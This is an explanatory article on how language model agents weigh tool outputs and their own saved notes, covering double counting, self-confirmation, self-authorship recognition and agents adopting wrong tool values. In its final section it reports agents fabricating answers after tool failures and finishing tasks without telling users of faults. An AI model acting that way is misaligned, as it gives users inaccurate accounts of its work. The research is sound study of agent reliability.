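# How well language model agents judge the reliability of their own tools and inputs

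## What it means for an agent to judge its own evidence

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. The tools may search the web, run code, open files or hand part of the work to another model. The agent bases all its conclusions on the text these tools return, and some of that text is wrong. Some of it also comes from the agent itself, such as notes it saved, files it edited and summaries it wrote of pages it had read. A careful reasoner would give its own text less weight than new information from an outside source, and often no weight at all.

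### The agent loop

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model gives the user a final answer instead.

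Each time Codex queries the model, it resends the history, including the model's earlier messages and tool calls. The model's context is all the text it can read at a given moment, and a tool return is the text a tool sends back after a call.

Suppose a research agent is writing a report that must give the year a paper mill closed. Company records narrow the year to 2019 or 2021, and both are equally likely. The agent searches the web, finds a local newspaper article that gives 2019, and saves a note, "mill closed 2019". It searches again and finds two more pages with the same year. The next day it rereads its note and writes the report. The article, the note and the two other pages all agree, but how sure the agent should be depends on where each of them came from.

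A context has a maximum length, and long tasks outgrow it. One way around the limit is compaction. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the whole conversation. In an early version, Bolin writes, the model wrote a summary to serve as the replacement. The other way is a memory store, a set of saved notes that the agent writes and later retrieves into its context. In the version that Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents, Claude asks to read or write files, and the developer's application carries out the request. A built-in instruction directs the model to view its memory directory before anything else and to record its "status / progress / thoughts" as it works.

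When an agent reopens a note it saved, the text comes back as a tool return, in the same kind of wrapper as a web page or a program's output. The wrapper identifies the call that produced the text but not who wrote it. The file name or a line in the note may show that the agent wrote it, if the agent included that information. Otherwise, a note such as "mill closed 2019" looks much like a finding from an outside source. Anthropic also recommends clearing old tool returns from a long context, since an agent seldom needs the raw text twice. This saves space, but the agent's conclusion can then remain after the article that supported it has been removed.

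### Accuracy, independence and authorship

Discussions of whether an agent "trusts" its tools tend to merge three questions.

- Is this source accurate? The newspaper may have printed the wrong year.
- Is it independent of what the agent has already counted? The two later pages may have taken the date from the newspaper.
- Did the agent cause or change it? The note is the agent's own work, and one of the web pages could be an encyclopedia entry that the agent edited that morning.

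A source can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A word-for-word copy of a correct article is accurate but adds no evidence beyond the original. An unreliable witness who was standing at the mill gate provides independent evidence, though only a little. A settings file that the agent has just rewritten reliably shows what the current settings are, but not what they should be.

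*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) builds an experiment on this separation, independently varying a source's past reliability, the quality of the present evidence and the ancestry of the records. The eight resulting conditions allow each factor's effect to be measured separately. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) distinguishes reports that introduce evidence from reports that inherit it. A judge that merges the questions can mistake copies for confirmation. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), one of four model judges accepted 6% of claims based on a single report and 71% when three outlets carried copies of it.

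People make both kinds of mistake. Someone may hear news from a friend and later remember it as coming from television, which psychologists call a source-monitoring error. Journalists and intelligence analysts use the term circular reporting when several apparently separate sources all lead back to one. The agent's counterpart to source monitoring is source attribution, which means telling whether it wrote a piece of text itself or received it from outside. Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what it was based on, and that record would settle the question.

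### What each piece of evidence is worth

By the standard of probability theory, the strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the claim by that ratio. Before the search, the odds on 2019 are even, or 1 to 1. Suppose the newspaper gets such dates right four times in five. Its likelihood ratio is then 0.8 divided by 0.2, which is 4, so the odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. A second source that also gives 2019, with the same accuracy and errors independent of the newspaper's, multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or 94%.

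A copy of the article adds no further evidence. Given that the article says 2019, the copy will too, whether or not the mill closed that year, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80%. A guess that the agent wrote down before it had found anything also adds no evidence. The agent would have written the same guess whether or not the mill closed in 2019, so rereading it leaves the probability at 50%.

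| What the agent has read | Correct probability of 2019 | Probability if every text counts as a new source |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper article | 80% | 80% |
| The article and a second, independent source | 94% | 94% |
| The article and a copy of it | 80% | 94% |
| The article and the agent's own note of it | 80% | 94% |
| Only the agent's own unsupported guess | 50% | 80% |

The mistake in the right-hand column compounds each time an agent counts the same evidence again. If it treats one newspaper's article, a copy of that article and its own note as three independent sources, it arrives at odds of 64 to 1, a probability of over 98%.

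The table also shows why careful reading alone cannot tell the agent how confident to be. Two reports that both give 2019 justify 94% confidence if they are independent and 80% if one is a copy, but the agent may see the same words in either case. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no rule using only the reports and their known accuracy can be right in both cases. At the newspaper's level of accuracy, the best compromise is about 87%, which is about seven points off in either case. Similar wording suggests copying, but two reporters at the same press conference may write nearly the same sentence, and a reworded copy may look independent. When Bara tested a filter that groups reports by similarity, changing the style of the reports moved the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of underlying sources moved it by 0.04.

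An agent should therefore count the evidence behind a saved note only once. If the article is still in the context, the note adds no evidence. If the article is gone, the agent should give the note the article's full likelihood ratio of 4, provided that it copied the year correctly. Bara calls the general principle "no-minting". Let Θ be the fact in question, E a body of evidence, and Y any set of reports made from E alone. Then I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E), where I measures how much information one quantity carries about another. Summaries, translations and second opinions on the same article can together contain no more information about the mill than the article does.

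Further summaries can still add information, because a second reading may catch what a hurried first reading missed. For numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, k reports whose errors have correlation ρ are worth k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. Bara uses this formula, as does *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026). The reports count in full when ρ is 0 and as a single report when ρ is 1. When ρ is 0.5, three reports are worth one and a half independent ones, and no number of reports is worth more than two.

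Bara tested this with a small language model that repeatedly estimated a company's revenue from the same short, invented memo. One method treated the readings as independent and produced ranges that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. The ranges contained it 94% of the time with a single reading, but only 26% of the time with 32 readings of the same memo. With 16 readings from 16 separate memos, they contained it 93% of the time. The model tended to repeat its own misreadings, with a correlation of about 0.72 between errors on the same memo. By Bara's formula, any number of rereadings by this model is worth at most about 1.2 independent reports.

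An agent can also discount evidence too much. Shao and colleagues built artificial cases in which two sources issued three reports each and the correct probability could be computed exactly. In some cases, reports with the same source label had independent errors, so all six deserved full weight. When told to count each source only once, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 744 of these cases, and their answers were further from the correct probability than without the instruction.

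One objection to the last row of the table is that a model's guess is seldom random, since it draws on training data that may well have included something about the mill. But the agent has that knowledge before it writes the note, so the knowledge belongs in the prior odds. If training left the model leaning 60 to 40 towards 2019, it should still be at 60% after reading its own note that says "probably 2019". *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) explains that, for a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the shift a report produces depends only on how often the source is right and how probable this particular wrong answer is when the source errs. The reasoner's earlier support for the answer enters once, through the prior.

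How much an agent should trust a tool's output depends on how likely the tool is to give that output by mistake, as well as on how often the tool is right. Kawada and Kellis give the example of a calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. If the calculator is right nine times in ten and its errors are spread evenly over a hundred values, a return of 137 favours 137 over the true answer by 900 to 1. If half of its errors on this sum are 137, the ratio drops to 18 to 1. A single reliability score doesn't show this difference, and it leaves out the most when the tool tends to make the same mistakes as the model reading it, as a sub-agent running on the same model might.

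Compared with the Bayesian standard, a model tends to give its own first opinion too little weight against a tool return. Kawada and Kellis estimated how much of its prior a model keeps after receiving a report, on a scale where a Bayesian reasoner scores 1. On arithmetic, the models scored between 0.20 and 0.65, and they kept less of their prior when the value came from a tool than when a user stated it. An opinion could therefore gain weight when it comes back to the model as a tool return.

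### Taking one's own action for evidence

A language model can mistake its own output for evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from DeepMind, traces this error to how such models learn, using a problem small enough to work by hand.

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. θ is the box with the prize, a is the box that somebody opens, and o is what is inside the opened box. An expert knows θ and always opens the right box. A model learns the pattern from many rounds but never observes θ.

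The model does well when it watches an expert choose. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the model infers that the prize is there (P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1) and predicts a prize with certainty. This inference is sound because the expert knows where the prize is and never opens box 1 when the prize is in box 2, so the likelihood ratio of the choice is infinite.

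Now suppose the model chooses in the expert's place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random, and box 1 comes up. If it goes on predicting as before, it treats its own pick as another observation and computes P(θ = 1 | a = 1), which is still 1, although the true chance that the prize is in box 1 is one half. If it had picked box 2, it would have given that box a probability of 1 instead. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

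The correct calculation treats the choice as the model's own, written do(a). This notation, from the mathematics of causation, means that someone set a from outside the usual process, so a no longer depends on θ. Ordinary Bayes' rule weights each possible θ by P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have made this choice. A model that chooses in ignorance of θ is equally likely to make the choice whatever θ is, so this factor cancels, leaving P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = ½. The model's own action therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, the same value that the table gives for the agent's guess about the mill.

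The model can still learn from what happens next. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". If the model opens box 1 and finds a frog, the do(a) calculation gives the right conclusion, that the prize is in box 2. The deluded model has given this outcome a probability of zero, so it has no consistent way to update.

The second example shows that the delusion can persist even when the model sees the results of its choices. A model imitates an expert at a row of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model does not know which machine is best and plays twenty rounds. In two of the three runs where it treated its past choices as evidence of which machine was best, it settled mostly on a wrong one. In one of those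 runs, it played machine 3 in nineteen of the twenty rounds and got five payouts. In all three runs where it treated its past choices as its own actions, it settled mostly on the best machine.

If the model plays machine 3 and counts that choice as an expert's, the odds on machine 3 against any given rival rise sixfold (0.6/0.1). A failure to pay should cut those odds to a third (0.25/0.75). Every losing round on machine 3 therefore doubles the model's odds that machine 3 is better than that rival.

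Language models learn from text by people who often relied on knowledge they didn't write down. That unwritten knowledge corresponds to θ. A person who writes "the mill closed in 2019" has usually checked. A model can produce the same sentence without checking, and if it then reads the sentence as it would read a person's, it wrongly infers that the claim was checked. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this error with an imagined fast-food assistant that announces cheeseburgers, accepts a correction to tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again.

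They also note that the delusion requires a hidden confounder, an unseen factor that influenced both the expert's actions and the outcomes. Conditioning on one's own actions does no harm without such a factor, and negligible harm when the observations reveal enough about it. An agent with the newspaper article in its context is therefore at little risk of being misled by its own sentence about 2019. The risk grows if the article is no longer in the context or never was.

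Training can also reduce the problem. Ortega and colleagues describe a scheme in which the model acts, an expert then shows what the right action would have been, and the model learns from the difference. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) deliberately produced the delusion in a task with fifteen levers. The model could learn the correct setting of the first ten from the experts' behaviour, but the last five depended on something only the experts could see. Further training on the model's own attempts reduced the delusion. The 2021 argument therefore explains how an agent can come to treat its own earlier output, or something derived from it, as fresh support for a belief, which is called self-confirmation. Only experiments can show how much self-confirmation remains in an agent whose developers have trained it on its own runs.

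### Adoption rate and override rate

Most experiments on tools measure something simpler than a probability. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let an agent call a real tool, alter only the part of its output that is relevant to the answer, and check whether the altered value appears in the agent's final answer. The adoption rate is the share of runs in which it does, counting only runs where the agent received the altered value. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. When web search results contained plausible wrong values, fourteen models averaged an adoption rate of 68.0% and an override rate of 56.4%.

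The override rate is the more informative of the two. People give agents search tools to find out what the model does not know, and an agent with no answer of its own has little reason to reject a plausible one. But a high override rate does not by itself show that an agent reasons badly. If a model favours the right answer to a yes-or-no question at odds of 2 to 1, and a tool that is right 95% of the time returns the opposite answer, the odds become 19 to 2 in favour of the wrong answer. A good reasoner would accept the tool's answer and be wrong. A high override rate is strong evidence of bad reasoning when the model was nearly certain of its answer or the tool's output was obviously absurd.

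Both rates also measure what the agent does with a value, which may differ from what it would say about it if asked. Kawada and Kellis had models judge proposed answers to logic problems in one set of trials and use them in another. Models that had correctly rejected an answer as invalid still adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases.

Both rates also measure only accuracy, because the experimenter plants a wrong value and checks whether the agent adopts it. An agent that reads one correct article about the mill, finds the same year in two copies and its own note, and reports the year as certain would score perfectly on both, even though all of its evidence came from that one article.

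## Telling self-written text from text received

An agent can discount its own text only if it can recognize it. Within one conversation this should be easy, because markers in the context separate the turns the model wrote from those it received. When the agent saves a note and reads it back later, the note arrives as a tool result, without the marker that would show the agent wrote it. To work out who wrote the note, the agent can search its context for the point where it was written, if that is still there, or judge whether the note reads like its own work.

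### Looking back through the conversation

In psychology, reality monitoring is the ability to tell whether a memory comes from perception or imagination. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a test of this ability from research on people. The model gets a list of word pairs. In half of them, the prompt supplies both words and the model repeats the second. In the other half, the prompt leaves the second word blank and the model supplies its own. The model then labels each second word "external" or "internal" and rates its confidence from 1 to 6.

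In both kinds of pair, the model writes the second word in its own turn, so the fact that it wrote the word doesn't show whether it came up with the word itself. That depends on whether the prompt contained the word or a blank. Similarly, an agent that wrote "2019" in a saved note may have copied the year from an article or guessed it to fill a gap.

Ranjan and colleagues arranged the task in three ways.

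- In a single turn, the model completed a pair, rated how closely the words were related, judged the source and gave its confidence, all in one reply.
- In a chain, it did these four things in four successive turns.
- In the delayed arrangement, it first completed all the pairs, either 10 or 20 of them, and only then answered questions about their sources. Each question showed just the first word of a pair.

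All six models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and the other two were Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

With no delay, every model identified all of its own words. That score overstates how well some of them can tell the difference, because a model that always answered "internal" would get it too. In the chain arrangement, one of the smaller Gemma models also answered "internal" for about half of the words it had received. Many errors on received words began earlier, when a model wrote a different word instead of copying the one supplied. Llama 3.3 did much better, identifying 94% of received words in a single turn and all of them in the chain.

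After a delay the pattern reversed.

| Delayed arrangement | Self-written words identified | Received words identified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, most of the models could hardly tell their own words from words in the prompt, and they tended to answer "external". One version of Gemma 3 attributed all of its own words to the prompt in 376 of 400 runs. Ranjan and colleagues used a measure called d′, which separates the ability to tell the words apart from a bias towards one answer. A judge who cannot tell the difference has a d′ of 0. Llama 3.3 was again the exception, scoring about 2 on the shorter lists. An unbiased judge with that score would be correct 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

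Most models did little better than chance even with only ten word pairs to look back over, though the earlier turns were all still in context. For an agent, the direction of the error matters as much as its frequency, because a model that mistakes a word it generated for one it received is treating its own guess as evidence. People tend to err in the same direction on these word pairs.

In half of the delayed runs, the model learned from each new prompt whether its previous answer had been right. Accuracy rose by 18 points on self-written words and fell by 20 on received ones, so on average the feedback removed the bias toward answering "received" without making the models better at telling the two apart. Llama 3.3 did improve slightly on the shorter lists, but the standard 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 began to swap the two labels and was wrong more often than right.

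The models' stated confidence did not signal these errors. In delayed runs that contained both right and wrong answers, the models rated their confidence in the right ones only 0.001 points higher on the six-point scale. Without feedback they were very slightly more confident when right, and with feedback they were very slightly more confident when wrong.

These models are older and had to reply in two fixed fields without reasoning first. A current frontier agent would probably do better if it searched its context for the blank. But when an agent rereads a note after compaction, the blank may no longer be in its context.

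### Recognising text by how predictable it is

Longer passages carry style that a single word mostly lacks, and G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models respond differently to passages they wrote themselves. The difference shows up in the entropy of the model's predictions, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability the model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one). Entropy measures how widely the model spreads those probabilities. It is 0 when the model is certain of the next token, 0.69 when the probability is split evenly between two tokens and 1.79 when it is split evenly among six. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text.

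Web pages differ from chat replies in many ways besides authorship, so G. and Lindsey also ran a more controlled comparison. Five models from different developers answered the same twenty questions, and each model then read all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own set. If one model's answers had just been easier to predict, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on those. For Llama 3.1, the gap between its own answers and the others was largest when the text was in the model's own turn, but it remained when the researchers moved the text to the user's turn or removed the turn markers. This kind of recognition could therefore persist when a model reads its own text back from a file.

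The gap grows with model size, from essentially none in models with about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 in those with about 70 billion. It also depends on training. OLMo 3, an open model available at successive stages of its training, had no gap after learning only to predict text. Fine-tuning on example replies produced a gap, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on pairs of better and worse replies extended it to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened it further. Fine-tuning on example replies and training on pairs do not use the model's own live output, and G. and Lindsey cannot fully explain why these methods are enough.

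What the models recognise may be something less than authorship. A model's own text consists largely of tokens it found likely, so it meets few surprises on rereading. G. and Lindsey located an internal representation of surprise in Llama 3.1, and when they pushed it towards higher values, the entropy of the model's predictions rose. They also fitted a simple relation between the two quantities:

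ΔH/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

S is the surprise of the latest token, or −ln of the probability the model had given it. H is the entropy before that token, which equals the expected value of S under the model's own probabilities, and ΔH is the change in entropy after the token. The slope a was similar in every setting. The constant β was near zero on web text but strongly negative in chat format, so in a chat the model's predictions became more certain even when S equaled H.

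On this account, low entropy is a sign that text is familiar to the model, whoever wrote it. Text that the model memorised in training also produces low entropy. An accurate outside report, worded as the model would have worded it, could look partly like the model's own work.

### Reporting authorship when asked

G. and Lindsey also told Llama 3.1 that researchers might have written the opening of its reply, let it answer a question, and then asked it directly whether they had. Given a prompt such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", the model tends to choose a food before writing its first word, and the stored computations for the user's prompt reflect that choice. When the researchers replaced these with the stored computations for a prompt about haggis, the model reported that somebody else had written its opening, although it had written every word. A swap in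 the other direction made it accept an inserted opening as its own.

The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, just before the verdict. Swapping only the part that concerned surprise and entropy had no effect, while swapping the rest had the full effect. The model's stated verdict therefore comes from a different mechanism than the drop in entropy, and asking a model whether it wrote something does not measure the recognition already present in its predictions. The model also cannot compare a text with an earlier intention when that intention is unavailable, as when an agent opens a note in a new session without the prompt that led to it.

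G. and Lindsey tested models well behind the frontier on simple questions. They did not test agents, whose contexts alternate between their own text and large amounts of tool output. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used more realistic transcripts in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They found that models' judgements of whether they had written earlier turns depended on surface cues and on whether the work had succeeded.

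### Recognising a model's style

In other experiments, a model reads a finished text and has to say who wrote it. The older results are mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models could distinguish their own outputs to some extent, and another in which they instead picked the answer that seemed best. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models did little better than chance at naming which of the ten had written a text, and most of them rarely claimed any text as their own.

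Frontier models have since become very good at part of this task. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five models to name the author of each text without tools or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 59%.

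Naming the exact model was harder. Opus 5.5 never did so for text from the 24 models released in 2026, and Fable 5.2 did so for one text in 1,792. They usually named an older model from the same company. Success depended on how long the model that wrote the text had been public, presumably because models learn these styles from writing in their training data. A newly released model has had little chance to learn its own style this way.

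An agent running on Claude can therefore probably tell that a long web page is Claude's work, but it cannot tell from style whether it wrote the page itself or another user's Claude did. Recognizing Claude's writing is still useful because two instances of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. A page by one of them therefore deserves less weight than an independent report. A terse note such as "mill closed 2019" contains far less evidence of style than the full-length texts in this experiment.

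When an agent copies information from a newspaper into a note, only the wording is the agent's own. Desai and colleagues tested a version of this distinction by asking models separately who had written a text and who had come up with its ideas. When a model had written up or polished a person's ideas, Fable 5.2 credited the ideas to a human 99% of the time. The reverse case, where a person had written up a model's ideas, was harder for some models. Fable 5.2 credited the ideas to AI in 98% of these texts, Opus 5.5 in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%.

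These judgements still depend on how a text reads. The models took precise factual detail as one sign that an idea came from a human, but an agent can also invent a precise date.

### Why recognition can raise confidence

Recognising its own text helps a model judge reliability only if the model then gives that text less weight. The drop in entropy doesn't cause this and may do the opposite, since a model that rereads its own words predicts what comes next with more certainty. A model can also predict with high certainty how a false sentence ends, so this certainty doesn't show confidence in the claim itself. But experiments that measure confidence in claims suggest a similar effect.

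Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models a multiple-choice question with one of its four answers and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. They placed the answer either in the model's earlier turn or in the user's message. Across six open-weight models, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on how they asked, when the answer was in the model's turn. For GPT-5.2 the difference was 8 to 22 points.

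The researchers did this with all four answers to each question, so the model had not chosen most of the answers that appeared under its name. The label alone raised its confidence in both right and wrong answers. Only one answer can be correct, so the four confidence figures should add up to 100%. The totals averaged between 135% and 243% when the answers were labelled as the user's, and between 198% and 315% when they were labelled as the model's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model trusts an answer labelled as its own because it assumes it would not have given a wrong one. This is the self-delusion Ortega and colleagues described with the prize and the frog.

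Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found a similar effect with answers the model had actually given. Gemma 3 chose between two possible latitudes for a city and then chose again, sometimes after advice attributed to another model. The researchers showed it its first answer in some trials and replaced that answer with "xx" in others. It changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible.

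The trials without advice isolate the effect, because a model gains no new information from seeing its own answer again. The model's final confidence matched that of an ideal Bayesian reasoner almost exactly when the answer was hidden, but was 21 percentage points too high when it was visible. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model of similar size, the effect on changes of mind disappeared, so the effect depended on whose answer it appeared to be. It also has limits. When asked the trivial question of which of two numbers was even, the model abandoned a wrong answer planted under its name in about three quarters of trials.

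These results are not necessarily pure error, because a model should give weight to an earlier answer that sums up evidence or reasoning it can no longer see. An agent that spent an hour on a question, for example, should trust its saved result over a fresh guess. This doesn't apply to the latitude experiment, where the model gave its first answer in a fixed short form without working anything out. Some of an agent's extra confidence in its own notes may be justified, but how much depends on the evidence or reasoning behind each note, which the agent can't determine just by recognising that it wrote the note.

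The tool tags around a reopened note may not prevent this ownership effect. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that text in an assistant's style still registers inside a model mostly as the assistant's, even when tool tags surround it. An agent could therefore trust a note in full sentences more because it reads like the agent's own writing. It could also mistake a terse note for an outside finding and give it the extra weight that Kawada and Kellis saw models give to values from tools. These experiments did not test either effect on saved notes, but in both cases the agent would be unlikely to give its own unsupported guess the correct likelihood ratio of 1.

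## What agents do when a tool returns a wrong answer

An agent has trouble judging its own notes partly because it may not know who wrote them. A wrong answer from a search engine or a program is a simpler case because the agent did not cause the error, the text is clearly marked as tool output, and the agent sometimes already knows the right answer. If agents handle this case badly, they are unlikely to do better with their own errors.

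When a tool returns a wrong value, the agent may accept it without noticing, or notice and carry on anyway. It may also finish the task without telling the user that something went wrong. What the agent does depends a lot on whether the fault is loud or silent. In a loud fault, the tool reports an error, such as a timeout or a missing file. In a silent fault, it returns a well-formed wrong value.

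### How often agents accept a wrong value

Yang and colleagues, whose search experiment produced the 68.0% adoption rate, also tested the same fourteen models with a sub-agent, which is a second model that reads a document and reports back, and a code executor, which runs Python code that the agent writes.

In the search test, agents wrote their own queries to a real search engine to answer 418 factual questions. Another model then rewrote the results so that a wrong answer fitted in naturally. For a question about who leads Germany's government, the wrong answer might be Olaf Scholz (a former chancellor), "11" (the answer to a different question) or "Teslan Fengrave" (an invented name).

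In the sub-agent test, agents had to summarize papers and novels, and received a five-sentence report on each. In some reports, the researchers replaced a true claim with a false one. For example, the report on *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, said that the design relies on convolution instead of attention. In other reports, they added a false claim and kept the true ones. For the code executor, they used 300 arithmetic problems, multiplied every number in the program's output by a fixed factor, and also reversed the sign in half of the problems.

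| Tool | Planted error | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | False claim replacing a true one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added to true ones | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
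| Code executor | Wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

No model was good at resisting wrong answers from all three tools. Muse Glimmer adopted only 4.9% of the smaller errors from the code executor but 67.7% of the plausible wrong answers from search. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but when the executor returned a wrong value for a problem they could solve, they gave that value 49% to 60% of the time.

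Agents were more likely to adopt a wrong value when it was plausible. They adopted plausible wrong search answers about five times as often as unrelated ones. With the smaller arithmetic errors, they adopted 56.3% of values with the right sign and 14.7% of values with the wrong sign. They also adopted wrong values more often when the calculation was harder to check. Among values with the right sign, they adopted 64.4% of wrong products and 20.5% of wrong sums.

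The pattern is clearest in exponentiation. Half of the wrong values the tool returned had a reversed sign, which made them impossible, because a positive number raised to any power is never negative. Eight of the fourteen models adopted between 45% and 50% of the wrong values, as would be expected if they rejected nearly every impossible value and accepted nearly every possible one.

Agents also adopted a larger share of wrong answers about facts that change more quickly, from 59.7% for facts that never change to 76.6% for facts that change often. The sub-agent results were similar, with agents adopting 24.0% of false claims about well-known older papers and 55.4% of those about papers published after the agents' training ended.

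Yang and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3 with and without reasoning before answering. Reasoning helped somewhat, as both sizes adopted fewer plausible errors from every tool. For the larger model, the adoption rate fell from 75.7% to 57.7% in search and from 37.9% to 19.2% in arithmetic.

Most of the fourteen models are small or built for low cost, so the researchers ran a shorter, 90-question search test on four stronger ones: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted plausible wrong answers in 49% to 59% of cases. Their override rates, based on one unaided answer per question, were 33% to 40%. The samples are small, so Sonnet 5's override rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 55%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but these four results don't suggest that the problem was about to disappear.

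Errors can also combine. In another test, agents had to look up a literary fact, match it to a number in a table and then do a calculation. Six models got over 98% of these tasks right when both tools returned correct answers, but only 20% to 26% when both returned wrong ones.

### The same number from a tool and from a user

Yang and colleagues gave six of the models the same wrong content as a tool return, as something the user reported, and as text under a "Context" heading. The form made little difference for search results and document summaries, except that adoption of search results rose from 75.4% to 82.7% under the heading.

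In arithmetic, by contrast, the models adopted 40.2% of wrong values when the code executor returned them, 1.8% when the user stated them and 3.8% when they appeared as context. On problems the models could solve unaided, they adopted the wrong value 39.4% of the time when it came from the tool and 0.2% of the time when it came from the user.

This is a much larger gap than Kawada and Kellis found when they compared tools with users, but more than the label changed. A model that gets a bare number from a user can work out the answer itself and compare, whereas a model with a code executor writes a program, may be able to see that the program is correct, and then reads its output. The prompt in the tool version also told the agent to "use the tool to solve the problem". Some of the gap may therefore arise because models delegate the calculation instead of doing it themselves.

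A test that pastes false text into a prompt can miss most of an agent's reliance on a tool. If these models had been tested only with pasted numbers, they would have seemed almost unaffected by wrong arithmetic.

### Noticing that something is wrong

An agent that adopts a wrong value may have missed the fault, or may have noticed it and used the value anyway. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured whether agents noticed the fault separately from whether they adopted the value. The study tested six models (reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3) on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a trading platform and a travel-booking service.

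In most runs, Kraishan introduced one fault partway through. Three kinds were loud: a timeout, a missing tool, and an error message saying that a parameter had the wrong name. The fourth kind was silent. The call succeeded, but Kraishan had changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Without being told which runs contained faults, another model then read the tool call, the return and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

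Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of runs with a loud fault and 58.8% of runs with a silent one. They also reported a problem 26.8% of the time when the call had worked properly. If they raise false alarms at the same rate when there is a fault, they actually noticed about 88% of loud faults and 44% of silent ones.

An agent's complaint is therefore weak evidence of a silent fault. Agents are 2.2 times as likely to complain when the fault is present as when nothing is wrong (58.8/26.8), a lower likelihood ratio than the newspaper's in the mill example.

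Agents noticed the three loud faults at almost the same rate, between 91.2% and 91.6%, even though the faults call for different responses. An agent can retry after a timeout but has to find another way to do the task when a tool is gone. All three faults produce an error message, which an agent can read without knowing anything about the task. To catch a silent fault, the agent has to compare the value with something else, such as the size of a fuel tank or the length a list had a moment ago.

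In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested this explanation more directly. They ran four agents on a real file system, with real databases and a local web server. In one experiment, they kept the task, the tool and the moment of failure the same, and varied only what the tool returned. They graded each final answer as correct, an honest report of failure, or a fabrication, meaning it asserted a wrong or unsupported value.

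| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial, misleading data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents gave more correct answers when the tool refused than when it returned part of the data. Every task had another route to the answer, and a refusal gave the agent a reason to look for it. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for accepting bad data on first contact and building on it. In 91% of runs where a tool returned partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the call at most once. The tool's response affected some models more than others, though. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a refusal, while Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, fabricated in 37% and 33%.

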